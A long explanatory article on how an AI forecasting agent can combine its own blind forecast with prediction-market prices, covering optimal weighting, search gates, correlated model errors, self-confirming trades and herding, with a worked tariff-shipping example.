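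An AI agent can look up the market price even when its prompt doesn't contain it, which can make it hard to tell knowledge from copying. Good Judgment reports that the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did as well as the market, but it had looked up market prices itself. It said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast, and for another it named a futures-based tool and Polymarket as its starting points. The test is also small, because the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year.

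Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the difference in Brier score on a single question like this is less than 0.01.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs regular tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The bots have improved rapidly. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of top bots scored −20.0 against the professionals, where zero means a draw. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −1.25 for spring 2026. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports −0.26 (p = 0.935). Wilson works for Metaculus, which sells forecasting tournaments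 and the services of its professionals.

The spring result came from 99 questions and had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus explains that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but that when the bots won, they often won by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The choice of bots makes a large difference to a team's score. A team of the summer's top ten bots almost drew with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An agent's owner can't assume their agent is as good as the best in a tournament.

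*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where humans and bots compete individually. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these tournaments, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

All this is strong evidence that AI agents with search can now forecast about as well as very good humans. It is only indirect evidence about whether they can improve on a market price, because Metaculus compares the two teams with each other and not with a market. An agent could match a professional on every question and still add nothing to a price that already reflects what both know.

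### What trading profits show

Profits are a more direct test, because a trader makes money only when the price is wrong in a way the trader can use. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Preseen's founder said the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Both companies sell or promote AI forecasts, and Alexander is repeating their founders' own accounts.

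If the Kalshi figure is right, luck alone is a poor explanation. When every price is correct, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying a trader's money by 57,000. But people heard about this trader because the strategy worked, and nobody knows how many others started with $35 and lost it.

Such profits are linked to added information. For a trader who follows the Kelly rule, pays no fees and is too small to move the price, each nat of added information multiplies wealth by a geometric average of about 2.7. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about 11 nats. That would require 120 contracts at the superforecasters' 0.091 nats per contract. At the ordinary models' 0.0012 nats, it would require about 9,000, which an AI betting on 300 contracts a week would reach in seven months.

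Fees would take most of an advantage as small as 0.0012 nats, so the AI must have known more than that about the contracts it chose. A trader can look at thousands of prices and bet only on the few that seem badly wrong, but the importer's agent has to give an answer about one particular tariff. An AI can therefore make large profits even if, on average, it knows very little beyond the price. A fast trader can also make money without forecasting well, for example by accepting old offers just after news breaks.

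The profits are also hard to repeat. When Alexander asked whether the AI could repeat its return, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money and other people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Their trades have moved prices towards these systems' forecasts. If an agent runs on similar models and reads the same news, much of what it knows may therefore already be in the price.

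## How to choose between deferring, combining and overriding

An agent that has a market price and a forecast it made without seeing that price must decide how much weight to give its forecast, from none (deferring) to all (overriding). The best weight depends on how accurate the agent and the market are, and on how often they make the same mistakes.

### The best weight for two imperfect estimates

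In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best weight for two forecasts whose errors average zero. Let s_a be the typical size of the agent's errors (their standard deviation), s_m the typical size of the market's, and r the correlation between the two. If the agent's forecast gets weight v and the price gets 1 − v, the variance of the combined error is

v² s_a² + (1 − v)² s_m² + 2v(1 − v) r s_a s_m.

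This is smallest where its derivative with respect to v is zero. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* go through the algebra and arrive at

v = (s_m² − r s_a s_m) / (s_a² + s_m² − 2 r s_a s_m).

Suppose the market's errors have size 1, the agent's have size 1.2, and their correlation is 0.5. The agent's weight is then 0.4/1.24, or 0.32. So an agent that is clearly less accurate than the market should still get almost a third of the weight. A higher correlation reduces both the weight and the benefit of combining:

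| Correlation of errors | Agent's weight | Reduction in variance compared with the price alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 3% |
| 0.83 | 0 | none |

The weight on the agent's forecast reaches zero when r = s_m/s_a. The agent's error is then the market's error plus unrelated noise, so the forecast adds no information to the price. At higher correlations the formula gives a negative weight, but an agent should normally use zero.

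In *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, Pitcan (2026) built a model of Italian league football matches from past goals and combined it with bookmakers' final odds. The best weight for the model was zero. A second model, based on shots on target, had a best weight of 0.35 when combined with the goals model, but zero when combined with the odds, which already reflected the information in it.

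Nobody can observe an event's true probability, so an agent's owner can't measure these errors directly. But settled questions are enough to estimate the weight:

v = average of (outcome − price) × (forecast − price), divided by the average of (forecast − price)².

The randomness in whether an event happens adds equally to both errors, so it cancels out of the formula. The result applies to probabilities, but the same weight works about as well on log odds unless the price is near zero or a dollar.

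### Why the forecast should come before the price

An agent that sees the price first will probably move its forecast towards it, and its errors will then resemble the market's. In the example above, moving every forecast halfway to the price raises the correlation between the two sets of errors from 0.5 to 0.84. The agent's owner could undo the change if the agent always moved exactly halfway, but it will move a long way on some questions and hardly at all on others. When it reports 65% after seeing a price of 62 cents, nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have said 66% or 80%.

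Seeing the price also improves the agent's score, which makes the lost information easy to miss. Alur and colleagues found that giving the market price to a model without search improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.103, closing about 42% of the gap to their agent with search.

Pitcan made a similar mistake in 2018, when he used bookmakers' odds as inputs to his models and then compared the models' accuracy with the bookmakers'. He now says that a model that has the odds and still predicts less accurately than the odds alone is discarding information.

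*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of giving a model the market price. The test used 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. The model, GPT-5.1, had news and the previous call's transcript. One of the researchers works for Kalshi.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.199 |
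| Model with the price included in its prompt | 0.167 |
| Model told to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

Telling the model to start from the price improved its forecasts a good deal, but they were still worse than the price alone. The final blend beat the price by only 0.001, which could easily be chance. An agent can still make a second forecast after seeing the price, as long as it keeps a record of the one it made before.

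### The procedure

1. Make a blind forecast. The agent should block prediction-market sites, discard articles that quote a price, and record its probability along with the main evidence and the date of each item.

2. Fetch and correct the price. The agent reads the contract's rules, finds the midpoint and the time of the last trade, and adjusts for lock-up, risk and known calibration errors where they matter.

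3. Screen the market. If a small sum could move the price past the point where the user's decision changes, the price should get less weight.

4. Explain the gap. The agent names the evidence that the market may lack, such as a private email, and checks whether any public evidence predates the price. The agent should also check whether it has misread the contract, and whether the price recently jumped for a reason it hasn't found.

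5. Combine. The agent averages its forecast with the price to allow for errors in reading the shared evidence. It then adds, in log odds, any evidence that traders lack. To avoid counting that evidence twice, it must leave it out of the forecast that it averages.

6. Record the result and score it against the price. The agent saves the blind forecast, the price, the weight, the reason for the gap and the final answer. When the contract settles, it scores the blind forecast, the price and the final answer on that same question.

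The fourth step takes the most judgment. One way to do it is to look for a fact that would settle the disagreement. Alur and colleagues built a supervisor to search for such facts, and it scored 0.1125 (lower is better), compared with 0.1140 for a simple average of their agents' forecasts. A supervisor that only reread the agents' reasoning scored 0.1168, so the improvement seems to have come from the new evidence. However, Murphy (2026) tried a similar method in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* and found that it did worse than averaging.

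Deferring, combining and overriding should be compared on the same questions. In Murphy's experiments, differences between questions explained 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between forecasting methods explained less than 3%.

### Working through the tariff decision

The importer should ship early if the chance of a tariff is above 70%. The agent's blind forecast is 80% and the price is 62 cents. Suppose first that the market is busy, the price needs no correction, and all of the agent's evidence is public and older than the price. The gap then comes from reading the same documents differently, so the agent should average. In log odds, with a third of the weight on its own forecast,

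(2/3) × 0.490 + (1/3) × 1.386 = 0.789,

which converts to 69%. Waiting costs $6,900 on average and shipping early costs $7,000, so the container waits. Any weight below 40% on the agent's forecast leads to the same decision.

Now suppose the market is thin, with errors of size 2 instead of 1 and a correlation of only 0.3 with the agent's errors. The formula gives the agent 82% of the weight, and the combined forecast rises to 77%. But in a busy market at 97 cents, the agent might give its own forecast a tenth of the weight, because agents that disagree with near-certain prices are usually wrong.

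The agent should add the effect of news that arrived after the last trade rather than average it in. Suppose a court upholds the government's power to impose the tariff, and the agent thinks this ruling is three times as likely if the tariff is coming than if it isn't. Neither the price nor the blind forecast includes the ruling, so the agent adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the 0.789. Once trading resumes and the price reflects the ruling, the agent should fetch the new price and drop the addition.

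| Situation | How the agent combines | Chance of a tariff | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy market, 62 cents | One third of the weight on its own 80% | 69% | Wait |
| Thin market, 62 cents | 82% of the weight on its own 80% | 77% | Ship early |
| Busy market, 97 cents | 10% of the weight on its own 80% | 96% | Ship early |
| Ruling after the last trade at 62 cents | Average to 69%, then add the ruling | 87% | Ship early |

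The agent should treat the supplier's private email like the ruling, because the email was not part of the evidence behind the 80%. If the supplier is one and a half times as likely to send such an email when a tariff is coming as when one is not, the email raises the probability of a tariff from 69% to 77%, and the container should leave early. Even this modest private evidence is enough to overrule the price, although the agent's reading of public documents was not.

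### Fixed weights

The simplest rule is to use the same weight every time. A teaching case from the Darden School of Business describes a media analytics firm that gave the Seattle Seahawks a 57% chance of winning the 2026 Super Bowl, while Kalshi was at 61% and Polymarket at 63%. The firm settled on an equal blend, about 60%. Equal weights are easy to explain to a client, but using them assumes the firm's model is as accurate as the market.

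That assumption is usually too generous to an AI agent. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents where lower scores are better, the average of four models scored 0.219 and the market price scored 0.176. Giving the models half the weight produced a score of 0.189, and giving them a fifth produced 0.179. These scores imply that the best weight for the models was about zero.

In busy markets, the best weight on the agent's own forecast has ranged from zero, in both *ForecastGym* and Pitcan's study, to one third, in Alur and colleagues' study. One third is reasonable for an agent that searches well, on a question with a price near 50%. An agent with no track record should start lower, at perhaps 10% or 20%.

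### Learned weights

Estimated weights, such as one learned from the agent's own record, often do worse than simple ones, such as an equal split. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, most explanations attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) says that an estimated weight can vary so much that it is often further from the best weight than an equal split is.

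An agent needs a long record to estimate v, the weight its own forecast should get, with much precision. If its forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points and the market's Brier score is 0.20, the standard error of the estimate is about 3/√N, where N is the number of settled questions. After 100 questions, the margin of error (two standard errors) is about 0.6 either way, so an estimate of 0.3 is consistent with a true weight of zero or of nearly one.

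A slightly wrong weight does little harm, though. If the best weight is v* and the agent uses v, its Brier score is worse by

(v − v*)² × average of (forecast − price)².

When the agent's forecast and the market price differ by 15 points, using a weight of one third when the best weight is zero adds 0.0025 to the expected squared error per question. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that noise in the forecasts can easily hide the effect of different weights.

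A sensible compromise is to start with a default weight and adjust it slowly as the agent builds a record. Suppose the default is one third and counts as much as 225 settled questions. If the agent's first 50 questions suggest a weight of 0.9, the new weight is (50 × 0.9 + 225 × 1/3)/275, or about 0.44.

### A gate that chooses whether to defer, predict or search

A gate is a rule for choosing what to do based on the question. Lee and colleagues suggest one with three options: defer to the price, forecast directly, or search and then forecast. They compare it to selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Declining more often makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. For an agent with access to a market, declining means returning the price.

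A gate for the importer's agent might defer when the price is near zero or a dollar and the agent has no new evidence. It might go straight to a forecast when the agent already holds something that traders lack. It should search when a plausible finding could change the decision. At 69%, waiting costs $6,900 on average. Suppose a search has a one-in-five chance of raising the estimate to 85%, and otherwise lowers it to 65%. The importer would ship early in the first case and wait in the second, for an average cost of

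0.2 × $7,000 + 0.8 × $6,500 = $6,600.

The search is therefore worth $300. If no plausible finding could raise the estimate above 70%, it would be worth nothing to this importer.

In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude beat the market when it made four to seven searches (skill score +0.109) and lost to it when it made thirteen or more (−0.115). This doesn't prove that the extra searches did harm, because hard questions may have led to more searches.

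Lee and colleagues did not build the gate, and their dataset would be too small to train a detailed one. Dividing each model's 750 forecasts by four price ranges, five dates and five subjects leaves an average of 7.5 forecasts per group. A gate with two or three simple rules is safer than one with a separate setting for every kind of contract.

Murphy describes a more gradual version that runs the same agent several times and moves the answer towards the market price when the runs disagree. The weight on the runs' average is

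Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²),

where K is the number of runs, σ² is the variance between them in log odds, and τ² measures how far the right answer tends to be from the price. With five runs and τ at 0.5, the runs get 83% of the weight if σ is 0.5 but only 36% if it is 1.5.

When Murphy tuned a simplified version of this idea on ForecastBench, the best setting made no adjustment for disagreement. Runs of one model can also agree because they all make the same mistake. In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether a map website would start using the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Only one of five runs took into account that the site used fixed images, which someone would have to redraw. That run gave 28%, while the average was 57%. The site did not change the name in time.

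### Why large disagreements need the strongest reasons

A large gap between the agent and the price may mean that the agent has found something important, but it is also what a serious mistake looks like. Suppose one forecast in ten contains a serious mistake, such as a misread contract rule. Gaps have a standard deviation of 30 points when there is a mistake and 8 points otherwise. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the chance that a mistake is involved rises quickly:

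| Gap between forecast and price | Chance of a serious mistake |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 3% |
| 18 points | 24% |
| 25 points | 73% |

The harm from a wrong weight grows with the square of the gap between the agent's forecast and the market price, so an unjustified 20-point disagreement does sixteen times as much harm as a 5-point one. An agent should therefore give its forecast less weight as the gap widens, unless it can explain the gap with specific evidence, such as a court ruling published at 4 p.m. when the last trade was at 2 p.m. A claim that the market is underestimating political momentum isn't enough, because traders could have had the same thought.

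An agent also needs much stronger evidence to justify the same gap when the price is near certainty. Moving from 98% down to 80% takes evidence about twelve times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will, while moving from 62% up to 80% takes evidence only about two and a half times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't.

Test results fit this pattern. When the price was between 30 and 40 cents or between 60 and 70, and Claude disagreed by more than 20 points, the outcome favoured Claude's side in 65% of 52 cases. That is worse than its record near 50 cents but far better than on near-certain contracts. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where the model and the price fell on opposite sides of 50%. The model was closer to the outcome in 22 of 38 cases when the price was between 50 and 70 cents, but in only 1 of 14 when the price was above 70 cents. The tariff contract,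 at 62 cents, is in the range where an agent's disagreement deserves some attention.

### Sharpening a combined forecast

Averaged forecasts are often too close to 50%. Sharpening corrects this by multiplying the log odds of the combined forecast by a factor above 1. In the merger example with independent evidence, averaging gives 70%, and doubling the log odds gives the right answer, 85%. For two forecasters and a base rate of 50%, the right factor is 2 if their evidence is independent and 1 if they share all of it. With a different base rate, sharpening should move the forecast away from that base rate, not away from 50%.

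Sharpening can help a lot when cautious language models make the forecasts. Alur and colleagues multiplied the log odds of their ten agents' average forecast by √3, which improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A factor they had fitted to a different set of questions improved it less, to 0.1104. But sharpening makes a forecast worse when the forecast is on the wrong side of 50%.

An agent shouldn't apply the same factor after combining its forecast with a price. Doing so would turn the importer's 69% into 80%, as if the price had matched the agent's forecast. The factor corrects language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%, and a price may not have the same fault. It is better to correct the forecast and the price separately, combine them, and move the result further from 50% only if past combinations have been too close to it.

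A model can also seem to add information when combining it with the odds only makes them more extreme. When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best weight for the football model was −0.225. The model's forecasts were less extreme than the odds, so subtracting part of them pushed the odds further towards certainty. The improvement on later seasons was too small to distinguish from chance.

### When the choice makes no difference

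The importer only needs to choose between 62% and 80% because the decision changes at 70%. If shipping early cost $5,000 instead of $7,000, it would be worthwhile at either probability, and if it cost $9,000, waiting would be better at either. An agent should check whether the two estimates lead to different decisions before spending money on searches or deciding how to weight them.

Even when the choice matters, the cost of a mistake is limited. If the true probability is 80%, waiting costs the importer $1,000 more on average than shipping early. If it is 62%, shipping early costs $800 more than waiting. Research into which number is better therefore can't be worth more than $1,000.

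When the estimate is close to 70%, the loss is much smaller. With the modest correction for political prices suggested earlier, a price of 62 cents becomes a probability of 65%, and the combined estimate rises from 69% to 71%. The importer should now ship early instead of waiting, but the expected saving is only about $60. The agent can tell the importer that the two options cost about the same and let the importer decide on other grounds, such as whether the warehouse has room.

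### Signs that a rule is failing

Some signs appear before many contracts have settled:

- Prices tend to move away from the agent's forecasts in the following days. If the agent has information that traders lack, prices should on average move towards it.
- The gaps that the agent explained with new evidence turn out no better than the ones it couldn't explain.
- Blind forecasts get steadily closer to prices, which may mean that the agent is finding prices in the news.
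- Most of the agent's losses come from a few large disagreements, particularly with near-certain prices.
- The estimated weight falls towards zero as questions settle.

The first sign is quick to appear, but it only shows whether traders came round to the agent's view. The last is the most direct test, and it takes a long time. If the market's Brier score is 0.20 and the best weight really is one third, this is how many independent questions give an 80% chance of showing that it is above zero:

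| Typical gap between forecast and price | Settled questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 5,700 |
| 10 points | 1,400 |
| 15 points | 630 |
| 20 points | 350 |
| 30 points | 160 |

Comparing the Brier scores of the combination and the price takes about four times as many questions as testing whether the best weight is above zero. The combination scores better than the price whenever the best weight is above one sixth, so the comparison has to distinguish one third from one sixth, a difference half as large as that between one third and zero.

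People often suggest using fewer questions. *The forecasting proficiency test* says it takes about 100 to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones. That may be enough when the differences are large, but a combination that gives the price two-thirds of the weight can't differ much from the price. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and one whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster still won about 24% of contests with 50 questions. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

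An owner who checks the results after every question and stops at the first significant one will also see many false alarms, because ordinary tests assume that the number of questions was fixed in advance. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) offers a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of intervals for the average difference in scores that stays valid however often someone looks. The owner can check it every day and change the rule once the interval excludes zero.

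If the agent lost because it misread a contract or used a price from before the news, its owner can fix that after a single case, without gathering statistics.

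## What happens when many AI agents read and trade the same prices

A rule that works for one agent can fail when thousands follow it. One importer's agent hardly affects the tariff contract's price, whether it defers to it or bets against it. But suppose most traders are agents that run on a few similar models, read the same news and look at the price before they trade. They may copy the price instead of adding information to it, all make the same mistake, or treat a price they moved themselves as confirmation that they were right.

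### Copying delays the news

Suppose a forecasting site publishes the probability of a tariff once a round, as the average of its agents' reports. Each agent gives the last published figure a weight of 0.9 and its own estimate a weight of 0.1. The figure stands at 62% when a court ruling comes out, and every agent reads the ruling and estimates 82%. The next published figure is

0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 82 = 64%.

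Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so 0.9ⁿ of the original gap is left after n rounds. The figure passes the importer's 70% threshold in the fifth round and reaches 80% in the 22nd, when it reflects 90% of the news. Copying causes the whole delay, since every agent had read the ruling before the first round.

| Weight on the last figure | Rounds until the figure absorbs 90% of the news |
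|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |

A false figure takes just as long to correct. If someone pushes the figure from 62% to 82% without any news, it is still above 70% eight rounds later, and importers who rely on it will have shipped early unnecessarily.

On an exchange, copying the price makes it easier for a single order to move it. Traders with logarithmic utility buy in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, so a trader who first moves their belief nine-tenths of the way to the current price buys only a tenth as many contracts. If every trader does this, the price still settles in the right place when nothing disturbs it, but an order that would have moved it by one point now moves it by about ten.

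An agent that defers completely has no reason to trade, so it doesn't distort the price, but it doesn't add its private information either. If a hundred importers each have a worrying email from a supplier and all their agents defer, the contract stays at 62 cents.

By Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, copying partly corrects itself. If copying makes a price slow to react to a ruling, whoever reads the ruling first can make more profit. But in a thin market, that profit may be only a few dollars.

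Automation could strengthen or weaken the incentive to gather information. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites research by Weller showing that algorithmic trading can reduce information gathering, and by Dugast and Foucault showing that abundant data makes prices more informative. Both effects are plausible for AI agents. They can read a court filing for a few cents, so prices should reflect public documents faster. But they don't make it cheaper to find out what officials are saying in private, and someone who pays to find out earns less if fast algorithms notice their buying and buy too.

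### A thousand agents can be worth two or three

Averaging many estimates helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose N agents make errors of typical size s, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/N].

The second part shrinks as more agents join, but the first part never does. The group is as accurate as a smaller group of independent agents, whose number is

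N / (1 + (N − 1) × r).

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.4, ten agents provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand or even a million provide about as much as 2.5.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet through an automated market maker on questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent agents. The ten-copy market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of one copy answering alone, and a market of 40 copies did no better either. The correlation between the errors of models from different families was 0.40.

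Much of the similarity came from preference tuning, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. These figures may be too high for ordinary forecasting, because they come from questions about misconceptions, where models trained on the same internet are most likely to make the same mistakes.

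Studies of forecasts also find that AI models' errors are highly correlated. Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 settled Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*). Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of their six models had an average correlation of 0.42 on events before the models' training ended and 0.62 on later events. Among the four Claude models, the average for later events was 0.75.

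These numbers overstate how often models make the same mistake. An error here is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so it includes luck that affects every forecaster alike. Two forecasters who correctly give every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads have errors with a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. So Spiro's 0.77 doesn't show that a hundred models are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human range comes from separate research on other questions.

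Questions with a known answer avoid this problem, and models still often make the same mistakes on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an equivalent figure of 87% for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

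Better models probably won't solve the problem. Kim, Garg and their co-authors found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models' trading decisions. The more capable two models were, the more alike they traded for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and having the same developer made no significant difference. That result rests on only 21 pairs of models.

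Computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm, or of very similar ones, algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can leave everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available. Their model is about employers ranking job applicants, but the idea carries over to forecasting. Suppose three traders each judge 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of the three is right 84% of the time. Now someone offers all three the same program, which is right 80% of the time. A trader acting alone should accept it. But if all three rely on it, they always agree, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

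A shared source of false information does even more harm. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The language models trading it saw a noisy estimate of that value. In one version, they also read eight comments every round, all saying the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When models made all the trades, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than when traders bought and sold at random. The test was extreme because the comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. But a false report on a major news site could reach thousands of agents in much the same way.

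There is little sign so far that models' errors have spread to human forecasters. Spiro followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' afterwards, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so the result doesn't rule one out.

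### When an agent mistakes its own trades for confirmation

Suppose the importer's agent also trades. It estimates 80%, sees a price of 62 cents, gives its own forecast a third of the weight and gets 69%. It then buys "yes" contracts until the price is 69 cents. An hour later it checks the price and applies the same rule to the same forecast:

| Check | Price the agent sees | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
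| First | 62 cents | 69% |
| Second | 69 cents | 73% |
| Third | 73 cents | 75% |
| After many more | close to 80 cents | close to 80% |

At the second check, the estimate passes 70% and the importer ships the container early, although nobody has learned anything new. The agent ends up giving the market no weight, when it meant to give it two-thirds. This can easily happen in a small market. With the automated market maker described earlier and b at 1,000, the first step takes 299 contracts and costs about $196.

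An agent can find its own trades in its order history, but it can't recognise trades by copies of itself. Suppose 299 importers use the same agent, and each copy reads the same documents and buys one contract. Together, the purchases raise the price by seven cents. The rise reflects a single model's reading of those documents, but to each copy it looks like agreement from 298 independent traders, because the copy can identify only one of the purchases as its own.

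The same confusion can pass from one market to another. One of the agents on the Public app that Grigera Naón described might buy a recession contract and push its price past 50 cents, triggering another user's rule to sell airline shares. A third agent could then treat the drop in airline shares as independent evidence of a recession. Checking whether related prices have moved is normally a good way to tell news from manipulation, but it is less reliable when programs automatically trade in one market in response to prices in another.

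An agent can also count the price twice without trading. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes asking GPT-5.2 for the Labour Party's chances at the next British election. The model's analysis cited betting markets that put them at around 27%. An agent that averages such an estimate with the market price gives the price more weight than intended.

### Cascades, and why prices prevent the simplest ones

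In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all end up ignoring their own information. Suppose a tariff has a 50% chance of being imposed, and importers decide one after another whether to ship early. Each has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Each sees what earlier importers did but not their tips, and follows its own tip when the evidence is balanced.

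If the first two importers ship early, the third can infer that both had tips pointing to a tariff, which together make a tariff 84% likely. A contrary tip of its own only lowers that to 70%, so the third importer ships early regardless of its tip. The fourth importer therefore learns nothing from the third's decision and is in the same position, as is every importer after it. This pattern is called an information cascade. With tips of this quality, about 16% of cascades go the wrong way, even when thousands of importers have tips that, combined, would have shown whether a tariff was coming.

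Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky pointed out in 1998 that a flexible price prevents this simple kind of cascade. Suppose the importers trade a tariff contract instead of choosing when to ship. It starts at 50 cents, rises to 70 after the first purchase and to 84 after the second. A third trader with a contrary tip thinks a tariff is 70% likely, so the trader sells at 84 cents. Other traders can infer the tip from the sale, and the price falls back to 70 cents. Because the contract gets more expensive as more traders buy it, traders keep acting on their own information.

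This protection is weaker when traders don't know how much information lies behind each order. Avery and Zemsky showed that herding can return if, for example, traders are unsure how many others are well informed. AI agents make this uncertainty more likely. Suppose the first two purchases came from copies of one agent that had read the same tip. The price still rises to 84 cents, though the evidence supports only 70. When the third trader sells on a contrary tip, the price falls to 70 cents, but it should be 50 because there is one tip on each side.

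A flexible price also doesn't prevent cascades among agents that read it without trading. For example, importers' agents that watch one another's shipping decisions can still fall into the original kind of cascade.

Language models may be less prone to cascades than people are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave models a herding task that financial professionals had done earlier. The models followed their private signals 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. But when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models joined more cascades, both profitable and unprofitable, so the low rates may not hold for agents that firms have tuned to make money.

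### Can AI traders pool what they know?

A price is most useful to an agent when it combines facts that no single trader has. Galanis tested whether trading between language models can produce such prices. In each of 1,772 small markets, three AI traders took turns buying and selling a contract through an automated market maker. Each trader had private information, and their combined information always determined whether the contract would pay.

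In one version, the contract paid $1 only if three facts were all true, and each trader knew whether one of them was true. When all three are true, a rational first trader moves the price to 25 cents, since the other two facts each have a 50% chance of being true. The second trader sees that the price didn't fall to zero, infers that the first fact is true and moves the price to 50 cents. The third makes a similar inference and moves it to $1. Galanis also tested two easier versions and a harder one, in which the third trader could work out the answer only by noticing that the second had left the price unchanged.

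| Difficulty | Median final price of the correct side |
|---|---|
| Easy and medium | almost $1 |
| Hard (the three-fact version) | 73 cents |
| Very hard | 50 cents |

Galanis compares the models' limit with experiments on people, most of whom manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. The models did no better when they could post messages, trade for longer or read a summary of what had worked in earlier markets. In April 2026 Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. There, they more often left the price near 50 cents and less often pushed it to the wrong answer. That helps an agent reading the price, because a price of 50 cents carries no information and so misleads it less than a price near zero or a dollar on the wrong side.

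These markets had only three traders, and nobody traded for fun or by mistake. Real markets are noisier, but their traders rarely need such long chains of inference. If a customs lawyer buys the tariff contract, other traders only have to work out that the buyer probably knows something.

### Bubbles and collusion

AI traders can also move prices away from the truth without any false news. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models into a market experiment designed for people. An asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 60. In each period, six agents forecast the next price, and the current price is

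(average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so even wrong forecasts nearly come true.

When all six agents ran on the same model, three models kept the price at or very near 60. Five produced bubbles at least some of the time, with prices more than five times the asset's value, as most groups of people had. The other seven did neither. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market, only two of them bubble-prone, and bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs. Gemini 3 Flash, which forecast exactly 60 among copies of itself, switched to following the trend when the other five agents did. It earned more than they did and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also switched, but made the swings smaller.

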